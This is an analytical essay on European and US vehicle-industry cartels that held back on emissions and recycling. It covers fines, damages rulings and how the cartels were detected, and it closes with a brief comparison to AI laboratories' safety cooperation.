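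Later behaviour shows that the German groups could have done better. When the new laboratory cycle replaced the old one, they raised the average dosage within the same model series by 0.21 percentage points, from about 1.6%. Their road emissions fell from 2.8 times the limit to about 1.5 times. Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude that the companies had chosen not to use SCR to its full potential. That seems right, but the improvement can't be credited to the end of collusion, because it followed the Volkswagen scandal and coincided with tougher tests and the Commission's inspections, any of which could have prompted it.

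The evidence that these cars far exceeded the emissions limit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the agreement caused this. The range of €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion is best read as the cost of the agreement if it led to the smaller tanks.

### Road emissions and the Commission's theory

The Commission's theory was that the carmakers had agreed not to clean exhaust beyond what the law required. The road tests conflict with that theory, and the conflict also affects how much harm the agreement could have done.

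If the Commission was right that competition would have led makers to cut emissions below the legal limit, the harm should be measured against those cleaner cars, and it would exceed the €5.57 billion estimate. The study's model excludes this possibility by assumption. The road tests give the Commission's view a little support. About a quarter of the cars met the limit on the road, and the cleanest emitted roughly an eighth of it, so doing better than the law required was technically possible in ordinary driving. The tests don't show whether customers would have rewarded it, however, and the average car emitted so much more than the limit that extra AdBlue would first have had to bring it into compliance.

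It is also disputed whether a car that passes the laboratory test but pollutes heavily on the road breaks the law. The question came before the English High Court in the diesel case that Cockerill decided on 10 July 2026. Some 1.6 million owners of Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels claim that their cars contain illegal defeat devices. They argued that a car's emissions controls must work on the road more or less as they do in the test, from −15°C to 40°C, with only narrow exceptions. The judge observed that this reading would put nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 vehicle, from every manufacturer, in breach of the law. At the other extreme, some makers argued that the law bans only true cheat devices.

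The case bears directly on AdBlue because the roughly 40 devices the owners allege include the way some cars were programmed to dose it. Of the four lead manufacturers in the trial, only Mercedes (formerly Daimler) belonged to the AdBlue cartel, and three of its four sample cars used SCR. Experts restored earlier versions of the sample cars' software and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road. These tests can show how a car actually behaves, which economists can only guess from the size of its tank.

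The trial cannot show what the agreement did, because it dealt only with part of the makers' liability for their own software. Even a ruling that a particular Mercedes car injected too little AdBlue would not establish whether Mercedes would have injected more if it had never met with the other makers. BMW and Volkswagen are defendants in the wider litigation but were not among the lead manufacturers.

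### What truck buyers overpaid

Truck buyers who sue for damages have to show an overcharge, the difference between what they paid and what they would have paid without the cartel. Their economists usually estimate it by regression, using a large number of truck sales to work out how the price depends on the model, its options, production costs and demand. If trucks sold in the cartel years cost more than these factors explain, compared with trucks sold in other years, the economists attribute the difference to the cartel.

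The Competition Appeal Tribunal gave the first UK judgment on damages in February 2023, in *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited* (2023), which also decided a claim by the telephone company BT. Royal Mail and BT had bought their trucks directly from DAF, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Reflections on experts pass on and other important lessons from CAT judgment*. The tribunal found that the collusion had raised the prices they paid by 5% (Clifford Chance, *In It for the Long Haul*, 2024). *Trucks cartel decision overcharge gets green light*, by the claimants' law firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, describes the ruling more broadly, as a finding of a material overcharge across the whole UK market.

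The 5% is a judicial finding on contested evidence, not a precise measurement. The title of Marcos's (2023) commentary, *Cutting the Baby in Half*, suggests a compromise between the two sides.

The Court of Appeal dismissed DAF's appeal on 27 February 2024. Casemine's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v DAF Trucks Ltd* presents that judgment mainly as a ruling on "pass-on", the defence that a buyer recovered the overcharge by raising its own prices. Pass-on can reduce what a claimant is owed, but it does not affect how much the cartel raised truck prices, because somebody further down the supply chain still pays.

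On 15 April 2026 the Amsterdam District Court (2026) found a higher overcharge, 7%, in a case brought by Retail Cartel Damage Claims (CDC), a company that sues on behalf of buyers who have assigned their claims to it. The case concerns roughly 60,000 trucks, according to CDC's *Trucks Cartels* (2026). Both sides submitted regressions, and the court took the one by CDC's experts as its starting point. One of those experts was Maarten Pieter Schinkel, who wrote the 2017 paper with Spiegel on sustainability agreements.

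The court also found that the cartel continued to affect prices until 30 May 2013, more than two years after the inspections. This affects both the damages and how they are estimated. An economist who treats 2012 as a normal year will compare the cartel's prices with prices that were still inflated, and so underestimate the overcharge.

On a truck that would otherwise have cost €80,000, the UK and Dutch overcharge rates come to €4,000 and €5,600. Both rates can be correct, because the UK rate concerns two large British customers of DAF, while the Dutch rate concerns a much bigger group of buyers and several manufacturers. Neither is an estimate of the emissions surcharges alone. The Dutch ruling is not final, because the Amsterdam District Court still has to decide which purchases count and how much of the overcharge buyers passed on. It is waiting for the Court of Justice to rule on a question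 about which country's law applies.

Other cases will end without any finding. MLex's *Truckmakers settle with Morrisons, Boots, others over UK truck-cartel litigation* (2026) reports that truck makers settled with the supermarket chain Morrisons, the retailer Boots and others in July 2026. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's order dismissing Boots's claim by consent, *Arla Foods AMBA and Others v Stellantis N.V* (2026), does not rule on how much the cartel raised prices.

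An overcharge may also have increased emissions, even if no maker delayed a launch. When new trucks cost 5% or 7% more, some hauliers will keep an old one for another year, and old trucks met weaker emissions standards. None of these rulings quantifies that effect.

### Whether cleaner trucks came later

Nobody has established whether the truck makers' agreements delayed cleaner trucks, and the General Court left the question open.

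The question came up again in the Amsterdam District Court, where CDC claimed that buyers had suffered a separate loss because trucks meeting the newest standards reached the market later than they otherwise would have. The court awarded nothing for this because it held that CDC had not sufficiently substantiated the claim. That ruling does not amount to a finding that the trucks arrived on time.

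Even a successful claim would have covered only part of the harm. A haulier can sue for money lost when a cleaner truck arrives late, such as a missed discount on road tolls. People living beside the road breathe the additional NOx, but they were not parties to the case.

The cartel's documents give the most reason to suspect a delay for Euro III, because the makers agreed to wait for the legal deadline. But that agreement delayed nothing if no maker could have been ready before October 2000. Any delay to Euro IV must have come before the agreed launch date of September 2004. The evidence gives less reason to suspect a delay for Euro V and Euro VI.

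To settle the matter, an economist would need the makers' internal development records, which would show when each engine was ready for sale, and evidence of how many hauliers would have bought it then. An earlier launch would have changed little if demand was as weak as Scania claimed. Any estimate of the resulting pollution also depends on when one assumes the engines would have launched without the agreement.

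The answer could matter a great deal because a truck's engine does far more work than a car's. Euro IV lowered the truck limit by 1.5 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. Suppose, for illustration, that a long-distance truck's engine does 100,000 kilowatt-hours of work a year. If its owner bought a Euro III truck because no Euro IV model was available, the limits would allow it to emit an extra 150 kg of NOx a year, about 75 times the extra NOx from a diesel car whose tank is 13 litres smaller. The truck would emit more for as long as it stayed on the road, so even a delay of a few months could have had lasting effects if enough hauliers had wanted the cleaner model.

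## How the agreements were discovered and punished

The Commission learned of each cartel from a member that wanted to escape the fine. MAN reported the truck cartel, and Daimler reported the car cartel.

MAN's report also ended the truck cartel, which was still active when inspectors arrived unannounced in January 2011. The carmakers ended their agreement without outside pressure in October 2014, when they gave up on a common tank. Daimler reported them more than fourteen months later, so the leniency policy led to their punishment but did not shorten the agreement.

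### From the diesel scandal to the inspections

The dates in the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish edition of its official summary, show that both leniency applications in the car case came more than a year before the inspections, though some accounts put the companies' confessions after them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2014 | The carmakers confirm that they cannot agree on a uniform tank |
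| September 2015 | The US Environmental Protection Agency accuses Volkswagen over its defeat device |
| 9 December 2015 | Daimler, seeking immunity, reports the contacts to the Commission |
| 4 July 2016 | Volkswagen applies for a lower fine |
| July 2017 | *Der Spiegel* reveals the carmakers' working groups |
| October 2017 | Inspectors visit BMW, Daimler, Audi and Volkswagen |
| 18 September 2018 | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
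| 5 April 2019 | The Commission sends its charges |
| 8 July 2021 | The Commission adopts its decision |

The timing suggests that Daimler came forward to avoid being exposed or losing immunity to another company. Once American regulators were investigating German diesels, old papers about AdBlue were much more likely to surface. Daimler also knew the consequences of not reporting first from the truck case, in which it had been facing charges since November 2014 and MAN had already secured immunity.

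Volkswagen may have had a more urgent reason to confess. It did so ten days after investigators raided its offices over an unrelated steel cartel, according to OCCRP's *EU Investigating Five German Carmakers For Economic Cartel*, a report by a network of investigative journalists. The seized files allegedly included evidence of the car cartel. If so, the authorities might have been about to find the agreement anyway.

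The inspections began on 16 October 2017 at one German carmaker, with officials from the German competition authority present, according to a Commission statement carried by Metaforespress. The Commission called the visit unannounced, but coverage in *Der Spiegel* had given the companies three months' warning. It is unclear why the Commission waited 22 months after Daimler's report to inspect. By then, two of the three groups had applied for leniency, so the inspectors had the most to learn from the third, BMW.

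### What an outsider could have noticed

Truck buyers could see list prices rise and new engines appear, but neither would have revealed the cartel. Makers that face the same legal deadline and similar costs may launch engines at similar times and charge similar prices without communicating. The Euro III agreement would have been especially hard to detect, because a maker that waits for the deadline looks the same whether it has promised its rivals to wait or sees no demand for an earlier launch.

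The carmakers' tank sizes were public and, by Rebstock's account, so were the aims of their talks. But the sizes varied too widely to suggest an agreement. A suspicious engineer could have worked out that many of the tanks were too small, and road tests could have confirmed the excess NOx. Each company could have caused such an emissions problem alone, so proving collusion required the companies' papers or a witness from the meetings.

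Individuals can now also report a cartel to the Commission anonymously, and answer follow-up questions, through an encrypted messaging system, according to the press release on the car decision reprinted in EACCNY's *Antitrust*. An engineer worried about an agreement could use it without waiting for the company's lawyers to apply for leniency.

We can only guess why the engineers kept minutes. Alé-Chilet and colleagues infer from the written records that the carmakers saw almost no antitrust risk. A simpler explanation is that engineers routinely keep minutes. The circles of five also worked on filler necks, software and requirement sheets, and nobody can run such projects without a record of what the group has decided. The truck makers had less excuse for putting things in writing, since some of them called their exchanges "potentially dangerous" in 2001, yet two years later one of them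 confirmed the Euro IV date by fax. Cartel members need to know what the others have promised, and a written message is the easiest way to make sure.

### The fines

| Case | Company | Leniency reduction | Settlement reduction | Fine (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, 2016 | MAN | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| | Volvo/Renault | 40% | 10% | 670.4 |
| | Daimler | 30% | 10% | 1,008.8 |
| | Iveco | 10% | 10% | 494.6 |
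| | DAF | none | 10% | 752.7 |
| | **Total** | | | **2,926.5** |
| Trucks, 2017 | Scania | none | none | 880.5 |
| Cars, 2021 | Daimler | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| | Volkswagen group | 45% | 10% | 502.4 |
| | BMW | none | 10% | 372.8 |
| | **Total** | | | **875.2** |

The carmakers also received a 20% reduction because the case was new. The 2016 truck figures come from *Antitrust* (2016), the European Commission's press release on the settlement. Scania's fine brought the truck total to €3.8 billion, which Vestager called a record for an EU cartel.

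Immunity saved MAN about €1.2 billion in the truck case and Daimler about €727 million in the car case. The other reductions depended on how early a company came forward and how much its evidence helped. Scania got no reduction. By not settling, it gave up a discount of about €88 million, a modest price for the chance that a court would throw out the whole case, but its challenge failed.

BMW received no leniency reduction, so its fine shows how the Commission arrived at these sums. Dividing €372.8 million by 0.9 removes the settlement discount and gives €414 million. Dividing that by 0.8 removes the novelty reduction and gives about €518 million.

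To reach that starting figure, the Commission took 16% of BMW's 2013 sales of diesel cars with SCR in the European Economic Area and multiplied it by 5.27, the length of the infringement in years. It then added another 16% of those sales as an "entry fee", a surcharge for joining a cartel at all:

fine before reductions = 16% × 2013 sales × (5.27 + 1) ≈ 100% of 2013 sales

Each carmaker's starting fine was therefore about one year's sales of the cars concerned. BMW's starting fine implies that it sold only about €516 million worth of them in 2013.

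The formula for the fine does not account for pollution. It also uses sales from 2013, the last full year of the infringement, when few cars had SCR. If the agreement influenced the many models that followed, as the estimates of its harm assume, those sales exclude most of the cars that caused the harm.

BMW complained that the Commission had entered uncharted territory but still calculated the fine as if for a classic cartel. Wolters Kluwer defends the calculation, arguing that the fining guidelines cover every kind of infringement, including new ones. But the entry fee was designed for the most harmful agreements, such as price-fixing and market-sharing, so BMW had some reason to object. The Commission answered that the Treaty expressly prohibits limiting technical development, and it therefore limited the reduction for novelty to 20%.

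BMW had prepared for a much larger fine, setting aside about €1.4 billion when the Commission charged it in 2019. It released around €1 billion of that in May 2021, after the Commission had narrowed the case. The final fine was about 7% of BMW's pre-tax profit for 2020. BMW says it never sought leniency because it thought the allegations were exaggerated and did not want to admit guilt prematurely. A reduction like Volkswagen's would have saved it about €168 million, but a company that admits everything at the start will find it harder to get charges dropped.

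### Whether fines of this size deter

The agreement is estimated to have cost society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. BMW and Volkswagen paid €875 million, about 56% of the lower estimate and 16% of the upper one.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues instead use a fine of €2.7 billion, which they judge "sufficient to repair welfare". This matches the total before any reductions. Removing the discounts one after another gives about €1.27 billion for Volkswagen and, if Daimler's €727 million already includes the novelty reduction, €0.91 billion for Daimler. Adding BMW's €0.52 billion brings the total to €2.7 billion. This total is a fair measure of how seriously the Commission took the conduct, but the companies paid only a third of it. Even the full amount would exceed the lower estimate of the harm but cover only about half of the upper one.

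The money from a fine goes into the general EU budget, and member states contribute correspondingly less the following year. The EU does not earmark any of it to repair the harm directly, whether through cleaner air or help for people with damaged lungs.

A company deciding whether to join a cartel compares the fine with its own gain, not with the harm to others. By the study's estimate, the three German groups together gained €0.20 billion to €0.41 billion in profit. A guaranteed fine of €875 million would easily have deterred them. But a fine is never certain, and the companies would still expect to profit from colluding if they thought the chance of that punishment was below 23% (on the lower estimate of their gain) or 47% (on the higher). If they stood to lose €2.7 billion, the thresholds would fall to 7% and 15%.

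Leniency makes discovery more likely, because each member may report the others, and it lowers the fines of those that do. Without Daimler's report the Commission might have collected no fines, so the reductions were probably worth granting.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that when the carmakers made their plan, they expected to pay at most 11% of the penalties they would face under a "collusion-proof" policy. Such a policy makes companies pay for all the harm their plan does to everyone else, so they go ahead only if society gains overall. The 11% limit assumes that no company joins a scheme that costs it more than it earns. On the study's lower estimate, the German groups gained €0.20 billion while everyone else lost €1.77 billion, so their gain was about 11% of the loss. On the upper estimate, the share is about 7%.

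A penalty far below nine times the actual fine would have made this particular agreement unprofitable, as long as the companies expected to pay it. But an authority rarely knows in advance how much a cartel stands to gain, and fining companies for the full harm works without that knowledge. The study concludes that competition authorities would need a broader remit to do this, so that they could consider pollution and whether companies are jointly breaking another law.

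The carmakers' behaviour suggests that the size of the fine was not the main problem in these years. Daimler was among the companies inspected in the truck case in January 2011, yet its car engineers reaffirmed the aim of small tanks that year and kept coordinating until 2014. Perhaps they knew few details of the truck case, or saw no resemblance between a price cartel and a discussion of tanks. A larger fine deters only people who realise that it could apply to them. The 2021 decision has made it easier for companies to see that this kind of coordination can be fined, and the next such cartel is unlikely to have its fine reduced because the offence is new.

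### Truck buyers and people who breathe the exhaust

Anyone harmed by a cartel may sue for damages in a national court, and the court need not reduce the damages even if the company has already paid a fine. Immunity from fines gives little protection against these claims. According to Wolters Kluwer, it prevents claimants from obtaining the leniency application itself and somewhat limits the company's liability for losses caused by the other members, but the decision binds Daimler as much as BMW.

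Truck buyers still have to prove their loss, but they have invoices as evidence. A haulier with a thousand trucks has enough money at stake to justify the cost of a long trial, and smaller buyers can pool their claims, as in the Amsterdam case.

Someone who lives beside a busy road has none of these advantages. The right to damages is broad in law, but this person would have to show that NOx caused an illness, that the NOx came from the cartel's cars, and that those cars would have been cleaner without the agreement. The Commission's decision proves none of this, since the Commission did not examine effects on health. The harm, roughly €1,330 per car over 14 years, is also shared among everyone downwind, so it may be large in total and still give no single person a reason to hire a lawyer.

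Car buyers face a different obstacle, because what they may have lost is hard to price. When the Commission opened formal proceedings in 2018, Vestager said that collusion "may have denied consumers the opportunity to buy less polluting cars", as quoted in WiredGov's *EC opens formal investigation into possible collusion*. On the economists' estimates, these buyers were better off overall. The law firm Kramer Levin expected an agreement restricting only technical innovation to raise peculiar questions about how to quantify damages.

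The two cases have since developed very differently. After the 2016 truck decision, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons predicted "monster follow-on damages claims", and the litigation continues more than fifteen years after the inspections. Some British claimants have won damages, and others settled as recently as July 2026. The Amsterdam court, whose case alone covers about 60,000 trucks, found a 7% overcharge but has not yet set damages. At an illustrative price of €80,000 per truck, the overcharge would total about €336 million, before interest and any deduction for costs that buyers passed on.

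No court appears to have awarded damages over the AdBlue agreement. The owners in the English diesel case are suing over alleged defeat devices, not over the cartel.

### What settlement keeps from the public

Settlement spared the Commission a court battle with the carmakers and led quickly to a public decision. According to the European Commission's *Cartels cases documents*, a list of its published files, the public version of the car decision appeared four months after the ruling. The public version of the decision against Scania, which did not settle, took two years and nine months. But if Scania had settled, the Gothenburg notes and the fax about Euro IV might never have become public.

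There is no equivalent for the cars, because the minutes of the circles of five remain closed. According to the European Commission's first refusal to release them, *GestDem 2021/4479* (2021), only the companies had seen the file, and many of its documents had come from leniency applicants. Promising applicants secrecy helps expose cartels, but it also hides much of what the members did.

The member of the public who asked for the minutes also relied on an EU law that gives special access to environmental information. Under that law, the public interest normally outweighs a company's commercial interests when the information concerns emissions into the environment. The Commission replied that this rule does not apply to investigations into possible breaches of EU law, so it did not have to say whether its file on diesel exhaust contained environmental information.

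## Similar agreements on American smog equipment and European car recycling

Authorities have brought at least two other cases against vehicle makers for jointly holding back on something that benefits the public. In 1969 the US government settled a suit accusing American carmakers of delaying pollution controls together. In April 2025 the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined most of the large carmakers in Europe over the recycling of scrap cars. The methods the authorities described in the two cases resemble each other and those of the truck and AdBlue cartels.

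### The American patent pool

In the 1950s, car exhaust was recognised as a major source of the smog over Los Angeles. The county and then the state of California tried to regulate exhaust, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early American emissions law. Carmakers responded through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Under an agreement of 1 July 1955, they licensed their pollution-control patents to one another.

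The Justice Department came to believe that this cooperation had become a conspiracy, and sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), summarised the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it from outsiders. The alleged conspiracy lasted from 1953 to 1969, according to the history website Pop History Dig. A central allegation was that the makers had agreed to install new devices only on a common date, so that none could gain by being first.

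The government's most telling example came from California, where, by its account, the carmakers agreed early in 1964 to tell the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. State law required such controls once California had approved at least two working devices. The state approved four in June 1964, all from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then fitted their own systems to their 1966 models.

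The episode suggests that the makers could move faster than they had claimed, but it doesn't prove that they had agreed to go slowly. A maker that faced buying a supplier's device for every car it sold in California had a new reason to hurry, whether or not it belonged to a pact. The suppliers had no reason to delay, because they sold devices rather than cars and an early deadline could only help them.

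The companies argued in their defence that pooling patents spread the technology. They said any maker could install a device another had invented without a dispute over royalties, and a small company like American Motors could use General Motors' research.

The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the settlement, contains some evidence that the companies were exchanging real engineering work. An appendix lists technical reports that they prepared or exchanged under the patent agreement in the two years before the settlement. These include a General Motors report on trapping fuel vapour in a charcoal canister, a Ford report on ceramic exhaust reactors and a Toyota report on catalytic converters.

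But free sharing also weakens the reason to invent. A maker that pays to develop a better device has to share it with its rivals, so it gains no lead over them. This matters much more for future inventions than for existing ones. The 1982 judgment left the companies free to license specific existing patents, but required them to send the Justice Department a copy of any new cross-licence that also covered future patents. They also had to report agreements to restrict publicity about their research or to assess the value of an outsider's patents jointly. An inventor has nobody else to sell to if the main buyers all agree on what a patent is worth.

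### A settlement without an admission

No court decided whether the conspiracy existed. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and was dismissed without issuing an indictment. According to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in *Smelly Business*, the Johnson administration decided against criminal charges and brought a civil suit, which the Nixon administration settled. The court approved the settlement, known as a consent decree, in October 1969.

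The companies admitted nothing, which mattered greatly to them because private claimants in the United States can recover three times their loss in an antitrust case. Claimants can use a judgment that the government wins at trial as evidence, but not a consent decree entered before any testimony. Los Angeles County, New York State and others therefore asked the court to insist on an admission of liability. The companies made clear that they would rather have no settlement than make one, and the judge approved the settlement without it. He did order the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that claimants could obtain it if they showed good cause.

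In August 1970 the State of Washington and fourteen other states asked the Supreme Court to hear their own case against the same defendants. In the private suits that followed, the companies argued that a court could only prohibit the conduct, which the decree had already done. The judge in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) read the law as also allowing injunctions against threatened loss or damage.

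The original decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The looser 1982 version allowed lawful joint research and joint statements to regulators, and it was to expire after five years.

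The 1982 version still prohibited two kinds of agreement that the government considered dangerous. The companies could not agree to delay installing a device or otherwise restrict each other's decisions on installation dates. They also could not agree to withhold individual statements from regulators, so regulators could still hear from a maker that could do better and judge the others against it.

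### The agreement not to advertise recyclability

European carmakers also worried about what regulators might learn. An EU directive of 2000 led to rules that at least 85% of a new car be recyclable and at least 95% recoverable, which also counts material burned for energy. The directive required makers to publish information on how they designed cars for recycling. It also required governments to encourage the use of recycled material in new cars, but set no minimum for it.

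The evidence comes mainly from the CMA's full decision, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025). On 29 May 2002, carmakers and trade associations held two meetings on the new rules. At the first, one participant reminded the others that, under the agreed industry position, "recycling is no competitive issue", so they must not use the published information to promote sales. According to an Opel note from the same period, a maker whose cars came out above the required percentages "should recalculate" so that the result stayed around 85% and 95%.

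The minutes of a meeting in November 2005 record the makers' concern that if one of them showed off excellent recyclability, the authorities might impose higher rates on everyone. According to the Commission, the makers also wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when they chose a car, which could reduce the pressure to go beyond the legal requirements. Low published figures fit both motives because they give regulators and buyers less reason to demand more.

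Some of the engineers had a more respectable reason. A Ford employee told the CMA that all cars are theoretically 99% to 100% recyclable, so a high figure would mislead customers. An Opel employee thought that the Hummer H3, one of the cars discussed in 2008, was at least 97% recyclable. A Mitsubishi employee said that higher figures came from a different method of calculation, not a better car. If so, the makers could have agreed on a common method and each published its own result, but they agreed on the result instead.

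It is unclear how many buyers cared about recyclability. The same Opel employee said individual customers were not interested at the time, but that leasing companies and other commercial buyers might be. In 2007 a Mitsubishi importer competing for a sale asked for the recyclability of a pickup truck because the customer wanted to know. A colleague asked whether the importer wanted to hear 85.1% or something much higher, such as 95%, and warned that giving the real maximum would make the "gentleman's agreement" meaningless.

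The makers also watched each other's advertising. In May 2007 they objected to a video on Renault's website that claimed 95% recyclability, and Renault's representative was to ask for a correction. Renault was more stubborn about recycled content. It had a public target of 50 kg of recycled material per car by 2015 and wanted to promote it. After one dispute with Renault, an Opel employee wrote that "the battle of competition will be disadvantageous for everyone".

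In June 2007, at Mercedes-Benz's headquarters in Stuttgart, the makers set out their position in the ELV (end-of-life vehicle) Charta. It committed them to avoid a "competitive race" in publishing figures on recyclability, recovery and recycled content. Renault obtained an exemption for recycled content. Some participants later described the Charta as non-binding guidelines, but the CMA needed to show only a common understanding. The makers reaffirmed or updated the document in 2008, 2010 and 2016.

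Under this agreement, makers could still build a more recyclable car but could not tell customers about it, which removes much of the commercial reason to build one. The CMA did not determine whether the agreement weakened that incentive, because it treated the conduct as a restriction by object and made no finding about its effects on competition or customers.

### The agreement not to pay dismantlers

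Under the same directive, the last owner of a scrap car must be able to hand it over for free, and the manufacturer must cover the cost if the car is worth nothing or less. In the UK, manufacturers meet this duty through two intermediaries, which contract with networks of licensed dismantlers. A dismantler drains the fluids, removes parts it can sell and sends the rest for shredding.

Dismantlers can often cover their costs by selling spare parts and scrap metal, but their profit depends on the price of scrap. The makers agreed to treat dismantling as profitable enough and to pay dismantlers nothing for it, a policy they called "Zero-Treatment-Cost". They also shared details of their individual agreements with dismantlers, according to the Commission's press release, which Auto Recycling World reprinted as *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million over end-of-life vehicles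 recycling*.

Any one maker could have refused to pay dismantlers, arguing that they earned enough from scrap. A dismantler that disagreed could then have looked for a maker willing to pay more, but the agreement removed that option. The CMA calls such an arrangement a buyers' cartel. Its press release *Car industry settles competition law case* points out that such cartels can discourage other companies from investing in better and greener technologies. The American charge about patents also concerned makers as buyers. In both cases, they allegedly stopped competing for something supplied by outsiders that would have reduced the harm done by cars.

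### ACEA, Mercedes-Benz and the fines

Much of this coordination took place in a recycling working group of the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, ACEA. The Commission found that ACEA had organised numerous meetings and contacts between the makers. The CMA found that ACEA chaired meetings and intervened when a maker acted outside the agreed terms. In 2010 the group decided against asking ACEA to approve the Charta because approval "may create problems in the context of antitrust considerations". The group kept using the document, though at least some of its members must have seen the legal risk.

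Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, reported the cartel to the Commission in September 2019, five months after the Commission charged it in the AdBlue case. The company received immunity from both authorities, which did not openly begin their investigations until March 2022. Some of the other companies then applied for leniency.

BMW and Volkswagen disputed the CMA's power to demand documents from their German parent companies. They won in February 2023 but lost on appeal in January 2024, according to the CMA's case page. All the companies eventually admitted their part.

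| | European Commission | UK CMA |
|---|---|---|
| Infringements | One, covering both agreements | Two, one for each agreement |
| Advertising agreement | May 2002 to September 2017 | May 2002 to September 2017 |
| Agreement not to pay dismantlers | Within the same single infringement | April 2004 to May 2018 |
| Companies fined | 15 carmakers and ACEA | 10 carmakers, ACEA and the British trade association SMMT |
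| Total fines | About €458 million | £77.7 million |
| Settlement reduction | 10% | 20% |

Mercedes-Benz avoided a Commission fine of about €35 million because it had immunity. The Commission fined ACEA only €500,000, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel* (2025), because it had already fined ACEA's members individually. It reduced Renault's fine because Renault had explicitly asked to be exempted from the agreement to stay silent about recycled content.

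About £62 million of the British fines, or 80%, was for the advertising agreement. British fines generally start from a company's sales in the affected market, which was all new cars and vans for the advertising agreement but only the handling of scrap vehicles for the agreement not to pay dismantlers. The larger fines therefore don't mean that the CMA considered the advertising agreement much worse.

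The law did eventually change. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1738* (2026), on designing vehicles for circularity, which repeals the two directives that set the recycling minimums.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | What the makers agreed | Lawful forum it grew from | Legal minimum it gathered around | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog equipment, 1953–1969 (alleged, never proved) | Date of installing devices; joint approach to buying outside patents | Patent pool and technical committees of the trade association | California's requirements, as they came in | No known insider; the Justice Department investigated through a grand jury |
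| Trucks, 1997–2011 | Prices; launch dates and surcharges for cleaner engines | Trade fairs and industry association meetings | Euro III to VI deadlines | MAN |
| AdBlue, 2009–2014 | Product features: tank size and refill range | Engineers' "circles of five" | Euro 6 NOx limit | Daimler |
| Recycling, 2002–2018 | Advertising; a price of zero for dismantlers | ACEA's recycling working group | 85% recyclable, 95% recoverable | Mercedes-Benz (formerly Daimler) |

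Like the AdBlue engineers, all four groups had lawful reasons to meet, and it was a small step from there to discussing how far each company intended to go.

Companies that want to limit their environmental efforts can settle on the legal minimum, whereas price-fixers have to negotiate a price, and each may want a different one. Everyone already knows the legal figure or deadline, and keeping to it attracts no suspicion. The truck makers' Euro IV date is a partial exception, because they chose it themselves.

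Such an agreement can also keep a minimum standard low. Legislators judge what they can demand partly by what companies already achieve. If the best performer hides its results, as the recycling agreement required, or if all makers give the same pessimistic estimate, as the American government alleged, the next standard may be weaker than it could have been. None of the estimates of harm in the AdBlue or truck cases includes this loss, which would be very hard to measure.

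Some of these agreements were easier to break than others. A truck maker that launched early or a carmaker that fitted a bigger tank had to change its product, but a carmaker could break the advertising agreement by publishing a number it already had. This may be why the recycling documents contain so many complaints about videos, brochures and press releases.

### Agreements that nobody has detected

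These four cases can't show how common such agreements are, because we can't tell from them what share authorities detect. Four cases imply about five agreements if authorities detect 80% of them, and about forty if they detect 10%.

The detected agreements may also be unusual in how much written evidence they left. In its decision the CMA quotes an earlier tribunal ruling that cartels are "hidden and secret", with little or nothing put in writing. Yet the truck makers left a fax, the AdBlue engineers kept minutes, and the recycling group wrote a charter and updated it for years. Such documents make a case much easier to prove, so the cases authorities win will tend to involve companies that were careless about leaving evidence. More careful companies may have made the same kind of agreement orally.

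The four cases are also not independent. The same company reported both the AdBlue and the recycling cartels. Once its lawyers had searched the files for one agreement, they were more likely to notice another and to know what immunity was worth. If the company had reported neither, there might be only two cases to compare.

The known agreements may also be unrepresentative in length. The truck and recycling cartels each lasted about fifteen years. An agreement that long creates more documents and potential witnesses than one that collapses after six months, so short agreements are probably underrepresented. Some very long ones may be missing too, because they are still running.

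Finally, the cases come from authorities looking for harm. Many other groups of engineers from rival companies have met to discuss fuel nozzles, test methods or crash safety, and nobody has counted how many went on to restrict competition.

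## What AI laboratories have agreed or proposed, compared with the two cartels

The leading AI laboratories share information about threats, sign joint statements on safety and talk publicly about slowing down together. No competition authority appears to have found that any of this amounts to collusion. The vehicle cases suggest what to look for in such cooperation, but they can't show that AI companies have done anything wrong.

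Four questions help distinguish the vehicle makers' useful cooperation from their cartels. Does an arrangement set a minimum that companies may exceed, like the requirement sheets for SCR parts, or a level that none will exceed, like the small AdBlue tank? Do companies learn from it how little safety their rivals will offer? Does it fix dates or prices? Can outsiders check what the companies are doing?

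### Threat reports and copied models

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety and security of the most capable AI. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony by the Forum's executive director, lists a mechanism for sharing information about AI threats as one of the Forum's achievements. The Forum announced the information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published a progress update in February 2026.

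Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers.

Telling a rival about an attacker is different from telling it one's own plans. If a laboratory warns a rival that people are using a certain trick to get past safeguards, the rival can protect its model and is still free to build better protection than the first laboratory has. A rival told that the laboratory won't fix the problem before next year would learn that it can wait too. The same security staff could exchange both kinds of information, just as the carmakers' engineers dealt with filler necks and tank sizes in the same series of meetings.

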